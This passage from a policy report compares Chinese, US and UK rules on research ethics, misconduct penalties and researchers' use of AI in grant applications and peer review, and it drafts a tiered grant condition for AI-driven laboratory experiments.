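The entry on public opinion reflects a political purpose absent from American and European research conditions. In their introduction to the 2025 draft of the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, translators at Georgetown University wrote that reviewers would confirm that a technology did not endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". The requirement for a second review could apply more clearly to a researcher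 who models how rumours spread than to one who uses AI to design a toxin.

The entry on autonomous systems might apply to a self-driving laboratory. A university that writes software to choose and run reactions with explosive solvents is arguably developing an autonomous system for a setting with safety risks, but one that only buys and uses the software may not count as developing it. The list would probably not cover the toxin designer if a scientist chose which designs to make, because the system would not be highly autonomous and a toxin is not a species. The project could still need an ordinary ethics review, and China's biosecurity laws apply separately.

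Chinese reviewers can re-examine a project after approving it, which suits AI-driven experiments. The project leader must also report changes in risk without waiting for the next follow-up review. But a laboratory that completes a round of experiments every two days would run about 90 rounds between six-monthly reviews, so in practice the safeguard depends on the leader noticing and reporting changes.

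Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported in May that the ministry would first test the new system in provincial-level regions that host national AI pilot zones. Some local authorities had already set a wider scope for review. Chongqing's science bureau, in *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引* (2024), listed using and supplying AI, as well as developing it, among the activities that need ethics review. A laboratory that only uses a commercial AI system might therefore need a review in Chongqing but not in another city.

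### Researchers' own use of AI

Separate rules cover how scientists use AI in writing, data analysis and peer review. The main national document is the Ministry of Science and Technology's *负责任研究行为规范指引（2023）*, a guide to responsible research conduct. Under the guide, researchers should not use generative AI to produce application materials directly, and they should not list it as a co-author or cite references it supplies without checking them. They should disclose in the methods section or an appendix how they used it. Peer reviewers should get permission from the review's organiser before using it.

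The guide contains less about AI in experiments. It allows researchers to use generative AI "reasonably" and within the rules, and warns about the risk of fabricated data. Some of its general advice would be more useful for AI-driven work. Researchers should keep complete and traceable records, hand the raw data behind a paper to their institution within a month of publication, and tell the authorities if their data reveal a possible serious threat to public health or safety. That last duty could apply to a hazardous design before anyone makes it. The US policy of July 2026 sets up no review at that stage.

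However, the ministry sent the guide to local science departments "for reference", in the words of its covering letter, *关于发布《负责任研究行为规范指引（2023）》的通知* (2023). The advice becomes binding only when a funder or institution adopts it or it is written into another rule.

NSFC's 2026 guide allows applicants to use generative AI to follow developments in their field and collect references, but a person must check that the information and references are genuine and accurate. Applicants must declare their use fully, label the content as national rules require and take responsibility for it. They may not submit an application generated directly by AI, or any AI content they have not verified. NSFC can stop reviewing an application that breaks these rules and impose further penalties.

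This grant condition carries sanctions, but NSFC will find it hard to enforce. If an applicant asks a chatbot for a full draft and then rewrites half the sentences, it is unclear whether the application counts as "directly generated", and reviewers cannot settle the question from the finished text. The duty to check references is easier to enforce, because a reviewer can look up whether a cited paper exists. The AI clause covers only the application, so it does not require grantees to disclose that they later used software to choose their experiments.

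The Chinese Academy of Sciences runs many of China's research institutes. In its 2024 advice, *关于在科研活动中规范使用人工智能技术的诚信提醒*, the Academy's research ethics committee asks staff and students to declare AI-generated simulated or test data and any AI analysis of raw data. It opposes presenting AI-generated data as experimental results. Users should record the tool's name, version, date and role in the work. The committee calls these points "reminders", and the document attaches no specific penalty to them.

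### What NSFC punishes

NSFC publishes its misconduct decisions with names, grant numbers and the length of each ban, so its enforcement is easier to study than that of many other funders. Its *国家自然科学基金委员会有关案件通报（2026年第1批）* (2026), which includes the bought application described earlier, has 20 entries, some covering several people.

| Main problem | Entries | Length of funding bans |
|---|---|---|
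| Lobbying or other breaches in peer review | 6 | Three years to life |
| Bought data or papers, fabrication, plagiarism and similar problems in publications | 7 | Three to five years |
| Copied applications | 2 | Three to four years |
| Bought applications, or bought data in applications | 2 | Three to five years |
| Misused grant money | 2 | Five to seven years |
| False ethics approval, with other breaches | 1 | Five years |

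NSFC also revoked ten grants and recovered the money it had paid. It imposed these substantial penalties on individuals, not on whole universities.

As with the integrity pledge, the notice cannot show how many people the penalties deterred. A single batch of cases also cannot show whether misconduct is rising or falling, because more cases could mean more cheating or better detection. The mix of cases partly reflects what NSFC was looking for. NSFC has been campaigning against applicants who lobby reviewers, a practice that Huanqiu's *推出7项改革!2026年度国家自然科学基金项目指南出炉* calls a stubborn problem, and several of the six peer-review entries involve lobbying.

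Only one entry concerns ethics review. An applicant at a hospital in Gansu province submitted a false approval document, applied more than once in breach of the rules and used other people's names without permission. NSFC did not fund the project and barred the applicant for five years. Unlike the approval in He Jiankui's case, the false document was detected before NSFC had paid for the research. The notice includes no case of a scientist who had genuine approval and then ignored its terms. Finding that kind of breach usually requires inspecting the laboratory or its records.

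No entry mentions AI. NSFC made these decisions between May and November 2025, before it published the 2026 guide, so they cannot show whether applicants follow the current AI rule.

### The review of retracted papers

China's largest recent check on published research began after Hindawi, a journal publisher owned by Wiley, retracted more than 8,000 papers with Chinese co-authors in 2023. Chemistry World reported that China had the world's highest retraction rate, at over 20 per 10,000 articles. On 20 November 2023 the Ministry of Education told universities to list all their papers that journals had retracted in the previous three years, explain each retraction and investigate possible misconduct. The universities had until 15 February 2024, according to Library Learning Space (2024).

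The task was large, with more than 17,000 retraction notices since the start of 2021 for papers with Chinese co-authors in English-language journals alone, according to Nature's *China conducts first nationwide review of retractions and research misconduct* (2024). Some retractions follow honest mistakes, and a co-author may have had no part in the misconduct, so the total is not a count of fraud by Chinese scientists. It also rises when a publisher starts checking its papers more closely, as Hindawi did.

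The ministry relied on universities to examine themselves. *Universities look for misconduct in retracted papers* (Liang, 2024) describes how one university in Henan province began its check after receiving instructions from the provincial education department. A university that finds serious misconduct may damage its reputation, so it has a reason to call a doubtful case an honest error. The government seems to have recognised this problem, since the science ministry later threatened serious but unspecified penalties for institutions that conceal or tolerate misconduct.

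The Publication Plan's *Reviewing retractions and research misconduct* (April 2024) noted that the results were still awaited, and the government does not appear to have published national findings since. Without them, outsiders cannot compare institutions or tell how many retractions led to a penalty, though the universities may have complied fully and punished many people.

### The curbs on cash rewards

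Punishing misconduct does little to change the reasons people commit it. For years Chinese universities based hiring, promotion and bonuses on papers in journals covered by the Science Citation Index, a journal database. A paper in a leading journal could earn its author as much as 1 million yuan, then about $150,000. In February 2020 the science and education ministries ordered institutions to stop paying bonuses for publications and to stop hiring or promoting people solely on their number of papers or citations, according to Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020). Researchers welcomed the change, though some feared that China would become less competitive in science.

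Early evidence on the effect of China's research evaluation reform is discouraging but thin. The Canada Research Chair on the Transformations of Scholarly Communication's *China's Research Evaluation Reform* lists a 2022 article by Fei Shu and Vincent Larivière under the title "China's evaluation reform did not change researchers' publication practices". The page also gives the article a second heading, a more open question about the reform's consequences for global science. Two years was too short for a firm verdict, because many papers published by 2022 came from research begun under the old incentives.

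A ban on bonuses also leaves other rewards in place, so a hospital doctor who needs papers for promotion still has a reason to buy one. In its 2026 notice, NSFC lists hospital staff among those it punished over papers with bought data or copied and faked images. The notice does not give the papers' dates, so some may predate the reform.

### The official account and its critics

Officials present the ethics rules as steady progress. In Yao's *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (2026), the expert Wei Yiming called the AI measures an "important extension, refinement and improvement" of the country's ethics system. China Electronics News emphasised that the measures help companies, which often lack the tools and standards to manage ethical risks. Among academics, Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin, in *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (2024), praised the 2023 measures for clarifying who is responsible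 and for adding the second expert review.

Critics of China's research culture doubt that more rules will be enough. Chinese academics and students told VOA in 2024 that misconduct was pervasive, and observers thought this would make it hard to address. These are opinions rather than measurements, and they concern integrity more than ethics review, but they are a reason not to infer good conduct from the number of rules.

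There is good evidence that Chinese funders impose severe penalties, but much less evidence about what ethics committees do. Committee members mostly judge their colleagues' work, as they do on American biosafety committees, and the institution is also the first to investigate a breach. The official announcements of the measures give no figures for how many projects committees have refused, changed or stopped, or for how often the second panel has disagreed with the first. The ministry could compile some of these figures from the annual reports that institutions already file on its platform. An independent team would also need access to a sample of project files and laboratory records to check whether researchers did what the committees had approved.

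## NIH, NSF and UKRI rules on the use of AI by researchers

The main American and British public funders have also written rules on AI, mostly about writing and reviewing grant applications. NIH, NSF and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which includes Britain's seven research councils, want applicants to propose their own ideas, reviewers to keep those ideas confidential and grantees not to fabricate data. None of the AI rules below requires a grantee to assess what could go wrong when software designs or runs an experiment.

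### Applications

NIH has the strictest rule. Since 25 September 2025, NIH (2025) has refused to consider applications that are "substantially developed by AI" or contain sections that are, because it does not regard them as the applicant's original ideas. It also accepts no more than six applications a year from each principal investigator (the scientist who leads a project), not counting applications for training and conference grants. NIH acted after finding evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round.

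If NIH detects AI writing after it has made an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which handles misconduct in research funded by NIH's parent department. Meanwhile, NIH can disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or terminate the grant.

NIH can easily enforce the cap by counting applications. The ban on applications "substantially developed" by AI is harder to enforce because the notice does not define that phrase and allows AI for "limited aspects" of an application. Like the Chinese ban on applications generated directly by AI, it leaves unclear whether researchers may submit a chatbot draft they have rewritten.

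The cap affects few people, since only 1.3 per cent of applicants submitted more than six applications in 2024, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly*. It will stop an investigator from submitting 40 applications, but it will not prevent a general rise in which many people each submit one or two more. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reported that applications to 12 funders around the world were on average 57 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2022, though AI may not explain the whole increase.

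NSF asks for much less. Its *Notice to Research Community* (2023) encourages, but does not require, applicants to describe in the proposal whether and how they used generative AI to develop it. Applicants are responsible for the accuracy of whatever they submit.

UKRI's *Use of generative artificial intelligence in application preparation and assessment* bars applicants from generating an application, or a section of one, without human involvement, and from using generative AI during interviews. UKRI expects applicants to be open about substantive uses, such as developing a hypothesis, analysing data or generating an abstract, but they need not mention using AI to translate, improve their English or cut the word count. UKRI promises that a declaration will not affect the assessment, and forbids assessors to speculate about whether an applicant used AI. NIH, by contrast, uses detection software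 to look for AI writing.

UKRI can impose heavy sanctions if an investigation fully or partly upholds an allegation of misconduct involving generative AI. It may reject the person's applications, ban them from applying temporarily or indefinitely, remove them from a project, end the related funding and reclaim unspent money. It can also choose a milder sanction, such as closer oversight of the person's research.

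Seven British organisations, including UKRI, the Royal Society and Cancer Research UK, also have a common position, which they revised in June 2026. It is set out in Wellcome's *Funders joint statement*, which repeats the ban on applications generated without human involvement and calls it "best practice" to acknowledge any AI output. This would include an AI translation of a proposal, which UKRI's own policy does not ask scientists to acknowledge. The statement refers applicants to each funder's policy for its requirements.

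Differences like these make it easy to get the rules wrong. AAO-HNS's *CORE AI policy 2026* (2025), from an American surgeons' society, told applicants that NIH had no definitive policy on AI in applications. The document is dated October 2025, a month after NIH's ban took effect.

### Peer review

The funders agree more closely on the rules for reviewers, which are binding, like the ERC's. NIH prohibits reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. NSF reviewers may not upload any part of a proposal or its review records to a tool that NSF has not approved, and NSF treats an upload as a breach of the confidentiality pledge they sign. UKRI lets assessors use AI to polish the language of a review, as long as they enter no part of the application.

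NSF's main reason is that it cannot protect information once an outside company's system has it. That reason is weaker for a secure system, and some funders are reconsidering. DORA, an initiative to reform research assessment, reported after meetings with funders in March 2026 that Germany's main research funder, the DFG, was considering guidance on how reviewers could use AI safely. The British funders already allow themselves to use secure AI tools to process applications, but do not use generative AI to make funding decisions.

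There are few published enforcement cases, and three from NSF ended without a penalty. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Case Closeout Memorandum* (2025) describes an allegation that a reviewer used generative AI to write a review for a graduate fellowship panel. The office also received a similar allegation about another panel and handled the case of a reviewer who had reported his own use. Each time, it advised NSF to clarify which uses were acceptable and closed the case with no further action.

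That was probably fair, because NSF's 2023 notice bans uploads to unapproved tools but does not explain what a reviewer may do with an approved one, and punishing a reviewer who owned up would discourage others from doing so. But after these cases, other reviewers have little reason to expect a penalty.

### Funded research

After a project is funded, the AI rules mostly concern misconduct. For awards made since 8 December 2025, NSF has defined research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, whether a person commits it directly or through "tools, including artificial intelligence (AI)-based tools". The definition covers proposing, performing, reviewing and reporting research. A chemist who knowingly publishes measurements that an AI agent invented cannot avoid a misconduct finding by blaming the agent.

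However, not every AI error is misconduct under this definition. According to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Research misconduct*, a finding requires a significant departure from accepted practice in the field and a preponderance of evidence, meaning that the allegation is more likely true than not. If a faulty sensor gives the software in a self-driving laboratory wrong readings for ten rounds, the team has many wrong results but has probably not committed misconduct.

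NIH brought its 2025 policy into its standard award terms with the March 2026 edition of its Grants Policy Statement. In its list of changes, NIH (2026) describes new sections on the application cap and the "appropriate use" of AI, which follow the 2025 notice and add nothing to it. The AI section is among the rules on submitting applications, so it appears to cover how a team wrote its proposal and not how it later runs its laboratory. The same edition added terms on buying synthetic DNA and posting the minutes of biosafety committees. Those terms address physical danger, but they apply whether or not a project uses AI.

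On 14 May 2026, the date given in FASEB's *Washington Update*, NIH and ORI staff published reminders about how the binding rules on research misconduct apply to AI. NIH may treat AI-generated data as fabrication or falsification if a researcher claims to have obtained them another way. Researchers could also commit misconduct if they intentionally, knowingly or recklessly alter images with AI without full disclosure, present invented references as real or copy large amounts of text through an AI tool.

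The remaining reminders are advice. NIH suggests that researchers describe which AI tools they used in the research and data analysis, in a way that supports reproducibility. For a self-driving laboratory, this is close to asking for a log of what the software did, but the suggestion appears under the heading "What researchers can do" and carries no penalty of its own. ORI is preparing further guidance on using AI throughout the research process.

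NIH's *Artificial Intelligence* takes the general position that the agency's existing policies are designed to govern AI in research even where they do not mention it. This is reasonable for many hazards. For example, a biosafety committee must review a risky experiment with recombinant DNA whether a person or a program designed it. But the policies do not tell the committee to ask how the program will choose the next experiment.

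### Models trained on human genomes

One NIH rule restricts AI models. NIH keeps genetic data from many research participants under controlled access, so scientists must apply to use the data and sign an agreement not to pass them on. A generative model trained on these data can memorise parts of them, and someone with a copy of the model might be able to extract a participant's genetic information.

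NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (March 2025) treats a generative model trained on controlled-access human genomic data as a "data derivative", subject to the same restrictions as the data. Researchers may train such a model if NIH has approved that use. They may share the model, including its parameters (the numbers it learns in training), only with collaborators who also have approved access. They may not keep the model after the project closes, though they can ask to renew the project. They also may not paste controlled-access data into a public chatbot.

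These terms are binding, but they come from the agreement a scientist signs to get the data, not from the grant. NIH described them as a stopgap until it issues further guidance. NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) asked in May how to prevent leaks without blocking innovation. In December, NIH (2025) proposed common requirements for protecting research participants' data.

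The notice is a useful precedent because it shows that a funder can control who holds a model and when they must give it up. However, whether it applies depends on the privacy of the training data, not on what the model can do. It covers a model trained on controlled human genomes to predict the risk of heart disease, but not one trained on published virus sequences to predict which mutations escape immunity. The virus model's makers can post it online without breaching these terms.

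### The proposal to disclose datasets

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed requiring federally funded researchers to disclose "non-proprietary, non-sensitive datasets" that AI models use during research and experimentation (quoted by Insights Association, a trade body for market researchers). *Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the plan also recommended considering the impact of applicants' earlier datasets when they seek new grants.

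This recommendation to agencies does not bind grantees until an agency adopts it. NSF's data-sharing rule of December 2025 does not mention datasets used by AI models. NIH's list of changes for March 2026 does not include such a requirement either.

Even if agencies adopted the proposed disclosure rule, it would do little for safety. The plan treats scientific data as a national asset and aims to get more of it shared. A team using a commercial biological design tool would not have to reveal the company's proprietary training data. A collection of sequences from dangerous pathogens, which a biosecurity reviewer would most want to know about, might be exempt as sensitive. The plan also calls for automated laboratories that scientists can use through the cloud, so the government is promoting AI-driven experimentation while its proposed rule covers only data.

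### Which rules bind

The table puts these rules in order of legal force.

| Rule | Status | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| NIH's refusal of AI-developed applications and its cap of six | Binding | Originality, fairness and reviewers' workload |
| UKRI's ban on applications generated without human involvement | Binding | Integrity |
| Limits on reviewers at NIH, NSF and UKRI | Binding | Confidentiality and expert judgment |
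| NSF's misconduct definition | Binding | Integrity |
| NIH's genomic-data notice | Binding on approved users of the data | Participants' privacy |
| UKRI's call for applicants to declare substantive use | Expectation | Transparency |
| Joint statement on acknowledging AI output | Best practice | Transparency |
| NSF's request that applicants disclose AI use | Encouragement | Transparency |
| NIH's suggestion that researchers describe their AI tools | Advice | Integrity and reproducibility |
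| AI Action Plan on datasets | Recommendation to agencies | Access to data |

The last column omits physical danger and harm to society. All the disclosure duties, which would help most in finding AI-driven experiments, are in the weaker half of the table.

### Whether authors disclose

Journals have asked authors to disclose their use of AI for longer than most funders have, and few authors do so unprompted. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) studied 5,114 journals. About 70 per cent had an AI policy, and nearly all of these policies required disclosure. They estimated AI use from the words in 5.2 million papers and found that it grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or 0.1 per cent, disclosed using AI for writing.

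Disclosure rose to 0.43 per cent of papers in early 2025, but He and Bu estimated that use was about 40 times that level. The ratio is rough and does not show how many researchers broke the rules. The method estimates how much AI text a large group of papers contains, without identifying individual papers, and it cannot separate light polishing from wholesale drafting. He and Bu looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgements sections, so they may have missed some made elsewhere. Gray (2025) also found evidence of substantial use, concluding in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* that AI tools probably helped produce more than 10 per cent of papers published in 2024.

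Disclosure rates are higher in studies of submitted manuscripts. In *Only 5.7% Disclosed AI Use! Why Researchers Need Unified Guidelines Urgently*, Enago, which sells editing services to authors, describes an analysis of 25,114 manuscripts sent to 49 biomedical journals in 2024. Of these, 5.7 per cent disclosed AI use. In surveys, 28 to 76 per cent of researchers said they had used it. Nair, also writing for Enago, reports on a study by the American Association for Cancer Research in which a detector flagged AI text in the abstracts of 36 per cent of 7,177 manuscripts. Only 9 per cent of authors disclosed any use when the association's journals asked them.

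Computer scientists disclose AI use far more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) found AI disclosure statements in 40 per cent of papers accepted at one major conference in 2025 and in 64 per cent of submissions to another for 2026. Both conferences had disclosure policies, but these may not fully explain the higher rates, because the field is unusually comfortable with AI and the papers are more recent than those in the journal studies.

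These statements mostly cover the less important uses. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists when disclosure was necessary. Respondents rated it most necessary for generating synthetic data, developing theoretical models and proposing hypotheses, and thought it mattered more when a human was less involved. Yet authors most often disclosed polishing text and editing code. At the two conferences, 98 and 77 per cent of statements lacked a declaration that the authors took responsibility for the AI-assisted work. A funder that asks only "Did you use AI?" can therefore expect many answers about correcting grammar. To learn about AI-driven experiments, it would have to ask whether software chose the hypotheses, the experiments or the analysis.

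The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026) argues that many authors confuse AI use with plagiarism and that policies "lack teeth". Its author, who owns an academic editing company, reports a surge in requests to remove signs of AI from texts, partly because customers fear failing detection tests. Stricter detection may therefore lead authors to hide their AI use instead of declaring it.

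### AI in grant proposals

Two studies estimate AI use in proposals, but neither compares it with what applicants declared, so nobody knows how much AI use in grant applications goes undeclared. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted words and phrases that language models overuse in 221,425 abstracts of funded projects. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, their frequency rose by 52 per cent at NSF, 27 per cent at NIH and 54 per cent at UKRI.

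To estimate how many abstracts relied heavily on AI, Naser measured the increase in the share of abstracts above a threshold that few had exceeded before ChatGPT. By this method, at least 4 to 8 per cent of NSF abstracts, 1 to 4 per cent at NIH and 3 to 7 per cent at UKRI probably had substantial help from AI. These estimates assume that human writing habits did not otherwise change.

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, also obtained about 5,700 confidential proposals from two American universities, including unsuccessful ones. They found that, among proposals by the same investigator, those with more AI involvement were more similar to work the agency had recently funded. At NIH, high AI involvement was associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher than low involvement, but they found no such association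 at NSF.

This does not prove that AI helps people win grants, since scientists may use it more for safe projects that NIH would have funded anyway. Most of the proposals also predate NIH's ban. But applicants who believe AI improves their chances have a reason to use it, and the ban discourages them from admitting it to NIH.

### What a detector can prove

NIH has said it will keep using detection technology to identify AI-generated applications. Its notice gives no error rates, and even a good detector will wrongly flag some applications.

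In a hypothetical example, a funder receives 1,000 applications, 200 of them written mostly by AI. The funder's detector catches 90 per cent of those 200 and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other 800.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly AI-written | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Other applications | 16 | 784 | 800 |
| Total | 196 | 804 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 196 applications, 16 of them wrongly (about one in twelve), so a funder that barred everyone flagged would punish 16 honest applicants. It also misses 20 applications it should have caught.

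In this example, 92 per cent of flags are correct, well above the "more likely than not" standard for misconduct, but that figure depends on how many applicants cheat, which the funder doesn't know. If AI had mostly written only 20 of the 1,000 applications, the same detector would catch 18 of them and wrongly flag about 20 others, so more than half of the people it flagged would be innocent.

The errors may also affect some writers more than others, because detection methods can, as He and Bu warn, mistake the writing of non-native English speakers or the formulaic style of some technical fields for AI text. Accuracy also changes over time. In 2026 the frequency of Naser's marker words fell at NSF and UKRI while it kept rising at NIH. Naser could not tell whether scientists were using AI less, newer models were writing differently or authors had learned which words to avoid, and concluded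 that such markers are not a stable tool for policy.

Even a correct flag from AI-detection software does not prove misconduct. It is evidence that AI produced the text, but it does not show whether the ideas came from the applicant, whether the use exceeded what the funder allows, or whether anyone meant to deceive.

A funder can reasonably treat a detector's flag as a reason to ask questions. It could request earlier drafts or interview the applicant about the proposed experiments, which is a more direct test of whether the ideas are the applicant's own. The more severe the penalty, the more evidence the funder should have beyond the flag, such as an invented reference in the application.

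## A draft grant condition for AI-driven experiments

The American and British rules on AI mostly govern what researchers write. In April 2024 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and executives who advised the White House, proposed a condition on the use of AI in the research itself.

### Responsible AI use plans

PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024) recommended that federal funders "consider updating their responsible conduct of research guidelines to require responsible AI use plans". Researchers who use AI would assess risks such as biased algorithms, leaks of sensitive information, irreproducible results and harmful applications. They would explain how they would reduce those risks and, in particular, how they would supervise any automated process. PCAST suggested modelling the plans on data management plans or combining the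 two. It also wanted data management plans to disclose any AI tool that would generate or process a project's data.

PCAST reasoned that research groups build on each other's findings, so one group's unreliable AI results can mislead a whole field. It thought the risk was highest when fully automated tools ran without expert supervision. Agencies could limit the paperwork by giving researchers a list of major risks and possible safeguards, much as Stanford's ethics review does with its template.

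*PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research* (McKenzie, 2024) reports that the council approved the report unanimously. The physicist Laura Greene, who co-led the working group, told the council that agencies "should require" the plans (minutes, *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, PCAST, 2024). The published text asks agencies only to consider requiring them, and no US funder appears to have adopted the idea. PCAST wrote the report under President Biden's AI order, which President Trump revoked nine months after the report.

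The data management plan was also a weak model, because most of the NSF projects that researchers checked at Oregon State University had not shared their data.

### Later proposals

Science academies have since offered more discussion than rules. The National Academy of Sciences' *US UK Forum on Science in the Age of AI* (2025) summarises two days of talks on subjects including scientists' responsibilities when using AI. A report on AI in the life sciences from the US National Academies discusses an "if-then" approach, which means deciding in advance which safeguards to apply if a given capability appears. According to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), it treats new biological data as an early sign of what AI models will soon be able to do.

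Biosecurity groups have been more specific. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes sorting biological design tools by risk, with guidance on who counts as a legitimate user and how to verify identities. HSToday's *Nuclear Threat Initiative Issues Guidance for Funders on Assessing Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that NTI has also published guidance to help funders spot proposals that could harm people through accident or misuse. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the research organisation RAND listed nine ways to reduce the risk of AI-designed bioweapons, including protecting biological tools and datasets.

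The same month, Harvard's Belfer Center published the proposal closest to a grant condition. *Deterrence by Resilience* recommends making biosafety and biosecurity compliance a condition of federal research funding. It would apply risk-based biosafety rules to every laboratory, including cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. It also calls for federal rules on AI models and autonomous laboratories that cross set thresholds "independently or when combined". The combination matters because a design tool and a robot may each be fairly safe alone but less safe when connected.

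Other researchers want to control the data used to train biological AI models. More than 100 endorsed such controls after a conference for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) then proposed five biosecurity data levels for newly created data.

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | No restrictions |
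| 1 | General sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| 2 | Data on traits of animal viruses, such as which species they infect | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | Data on traits of human viruses, such as how easily they spread | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Screening before access |

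At the two highest levels, researchers would run their code on a secure computer system and take away only results that had passed a check. There is some evidence that withholding data limits what a model can do. The developers of the genome model Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect complex organisms from its training data, and the model performed poorly on human viruses. It improved when other researchers trained it further on the kind of data that had been excluded. This improvement also shows the limit of the proposal, because much virus data is already public and the levels would not cover it.

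Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent board to write rules that would also apply to privately funded scientists. If Congress is slow, they would accept a first version from NIH. They criticise earlier US policies for requiring scientists to judge what is "reasonably anticipated", yet their own levels depend on what a model is "reasonably anticipated" to learn from the data. They acknowledge that the categories need more objective definitions.

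### The terms

No major funder appears to have combined these ideas into one condition. The draft below is for a public funder of laboratory science and draws on conditions that funders, universities and journals have tried.

The draft condition applies if an applicant answers yes to either of two questions. Will an AI system choose the materials, sequences or settings of physical experiments without a person deciding on each one? Will the project use or train an AI model to design any part of a pathogen or toxin, even if nobody makes it? The second question covers the design stage because the US policy of July 2026 sets up no review of it. Both questions are about what the team will do, because asking researchers to predict a result worked badly under the 2017 framework.

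The amount of supervision depends on the hazard. NIH's 1976 guidelines also matched precautions to danger, which let NIH relax them as evidence accumulated.

| Tier | Typical project | Review before funding | Human approval during the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Software varies the temperature and mixing time of harmless materials | The funder's staff check the form | One approval of the software's limits |
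| Standard | Software designs new sequences or chooses chemicals that could burn or poison someone | Two outside readers, one with expertise in the hazard and one in automation | Approval of each batch |
| High | The project involves a pathogen or toxin, or data at levels 3 or 4 | The institution's review committee and a central expert panel | Two people approve each hazardous step and any release of designs |

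Applicants write a plan of up to two pages that states what the software may choose, what will make it stop and who will supervise it. The funder copies these commitments into the award. At Stanford, reviewers found risks that most applicants had missed, but nobody checked whether the teams kept their promises.

The lead researcher and the institution attest to specific facts, for example that the limits are in the software and that they tested the stop control on a certain date. A general promise to behave responsibly would add little, since some Chinese applicants signed an integrity pledge and then copied other people's proposals. The plan also names one person with the authority to halt the work, and a deputy for nights and holidays. Many European universities failed to post trial results, possibly because nobody was clearly responsible for posting them.

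Before each hazardous physical step, the responsible person must sign, and the equipment must be unable to continue without the signature. EcoHealth's grant no longer contained an explicit order to stop, and NIH learned of the worrying result too late to intervene. However, people can start to approve steps automatically. Nobody can examine 96 sequences in a minute, so the software should show how each batch differs from the last and which designs come closest to a limit.

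The laboratory logs the model's version, the data it used, every experiment it proposed, each approval and what the equipment did. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend tamper-proof logs for sensitive biological data but warn that people often resist them as extra administration. The institution stores a copy of this log outside the laboratory each day, because NIH never obtained the notebooks it requested from Wuhan.

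The team reports an incident within 24 hours if someone is hurt, hazardous material escapes, an experiment exceeds its limits, a stop control fails or part of the log is missing. A fixed deadline avoids a repeat of the dispute over "immediate" notice in EcoHealth's case.

Grantees must state in papers from the project whether software chose the hypotheses, experiments or analysis, and give the log's reference number. Journal policies alone produced very few disclosures, so funders should also ask for the log number in progress reports, as NIH does for the archive numbers of papers.

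Each year the funder audits at least 5 per cent of standard projects and 25 per cent of high-tier ones, and checks a sample of applicants who answered no to both questions. Auditors compare the log with DNA orders and the robot's records. The July 2026 policy sets no minimum audit rate.

For an ordinary breach, the funder withholds the project's next payment until the team fixes the problem. Deposits of papers surged when NIH announced this penalty, whereas NIH rarely used the heavier penalty available for missing trial results. The draft reserves grant termination and funding bans for false attestations and repeated serious breaches.

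### One project under the draft

The hypothetical team working on the plastic-degrading enzyme uses a robot to test 96 AI-designed variants in each of ten rounds. The bacteria are harmless, but software is designing new sequences, so the project belongs in the standard tier.

The team files its plan and attestation with the application. A protein engineer and a specialist in laboratory automation read them. They object to a promise to "monitor the system closely" and ask for limits that someone can check. The university's biosafety committee separately reviews the genetic engineering where existing rules require it. In the final plan, the run stops if any of these things happens:

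- a variant differs from the original enzyme in more than 60 of its 300 amino acids, the building blocks of a protein
- the DNA supplier flags a sequence
- samples of the original enzyme give readings more than 20 per cent away from their known value
- the heater exceeds its set maximum
- the log stops recording

In round six, samples of the original enzyme at one corner of the plate appear far too active. The run stops before the model can learn from the false readings. The responsible person finds a faulty sensor, and the team repeats the round. In round eight, the tool proposes three variants with more than 60 changes. The team can discard them or ask the outside readers to approve a higher limit.

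The draft could miss a variant that stays within the limit but has an unexpected harmful function, and supplier screening may not recognise it either.

The staff hours below are assumptions for a one-year project.

| Task | Who does it | Assumed hours |
|---|---|---|
| Write the plan and attestation | Research team | 12 |
| Review the plan | Outside readers and the funder's staff | 6 |
| Program the limits, stops and log | Research team | 30 |
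| Approve ten batches | Responsible person | 10 |
| Check the log four times | University research office | 8 |
| Write reports and disclosures | Research team | 6 |
| Undergo an audit (a 5 per cent chance of 40 hours) | Funder and research team | 2 |
| Total | | 74 |

If two people work on the project full-time, for about 3,600 hours in all, the condition adds roughly 2 per cent to their working time. A project with 100 rounds would need 90 more hours for approvals, bringing the added time to nearly 5 per cent. The team could save most of the programming time on its next project by reusing the software.

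### Objections

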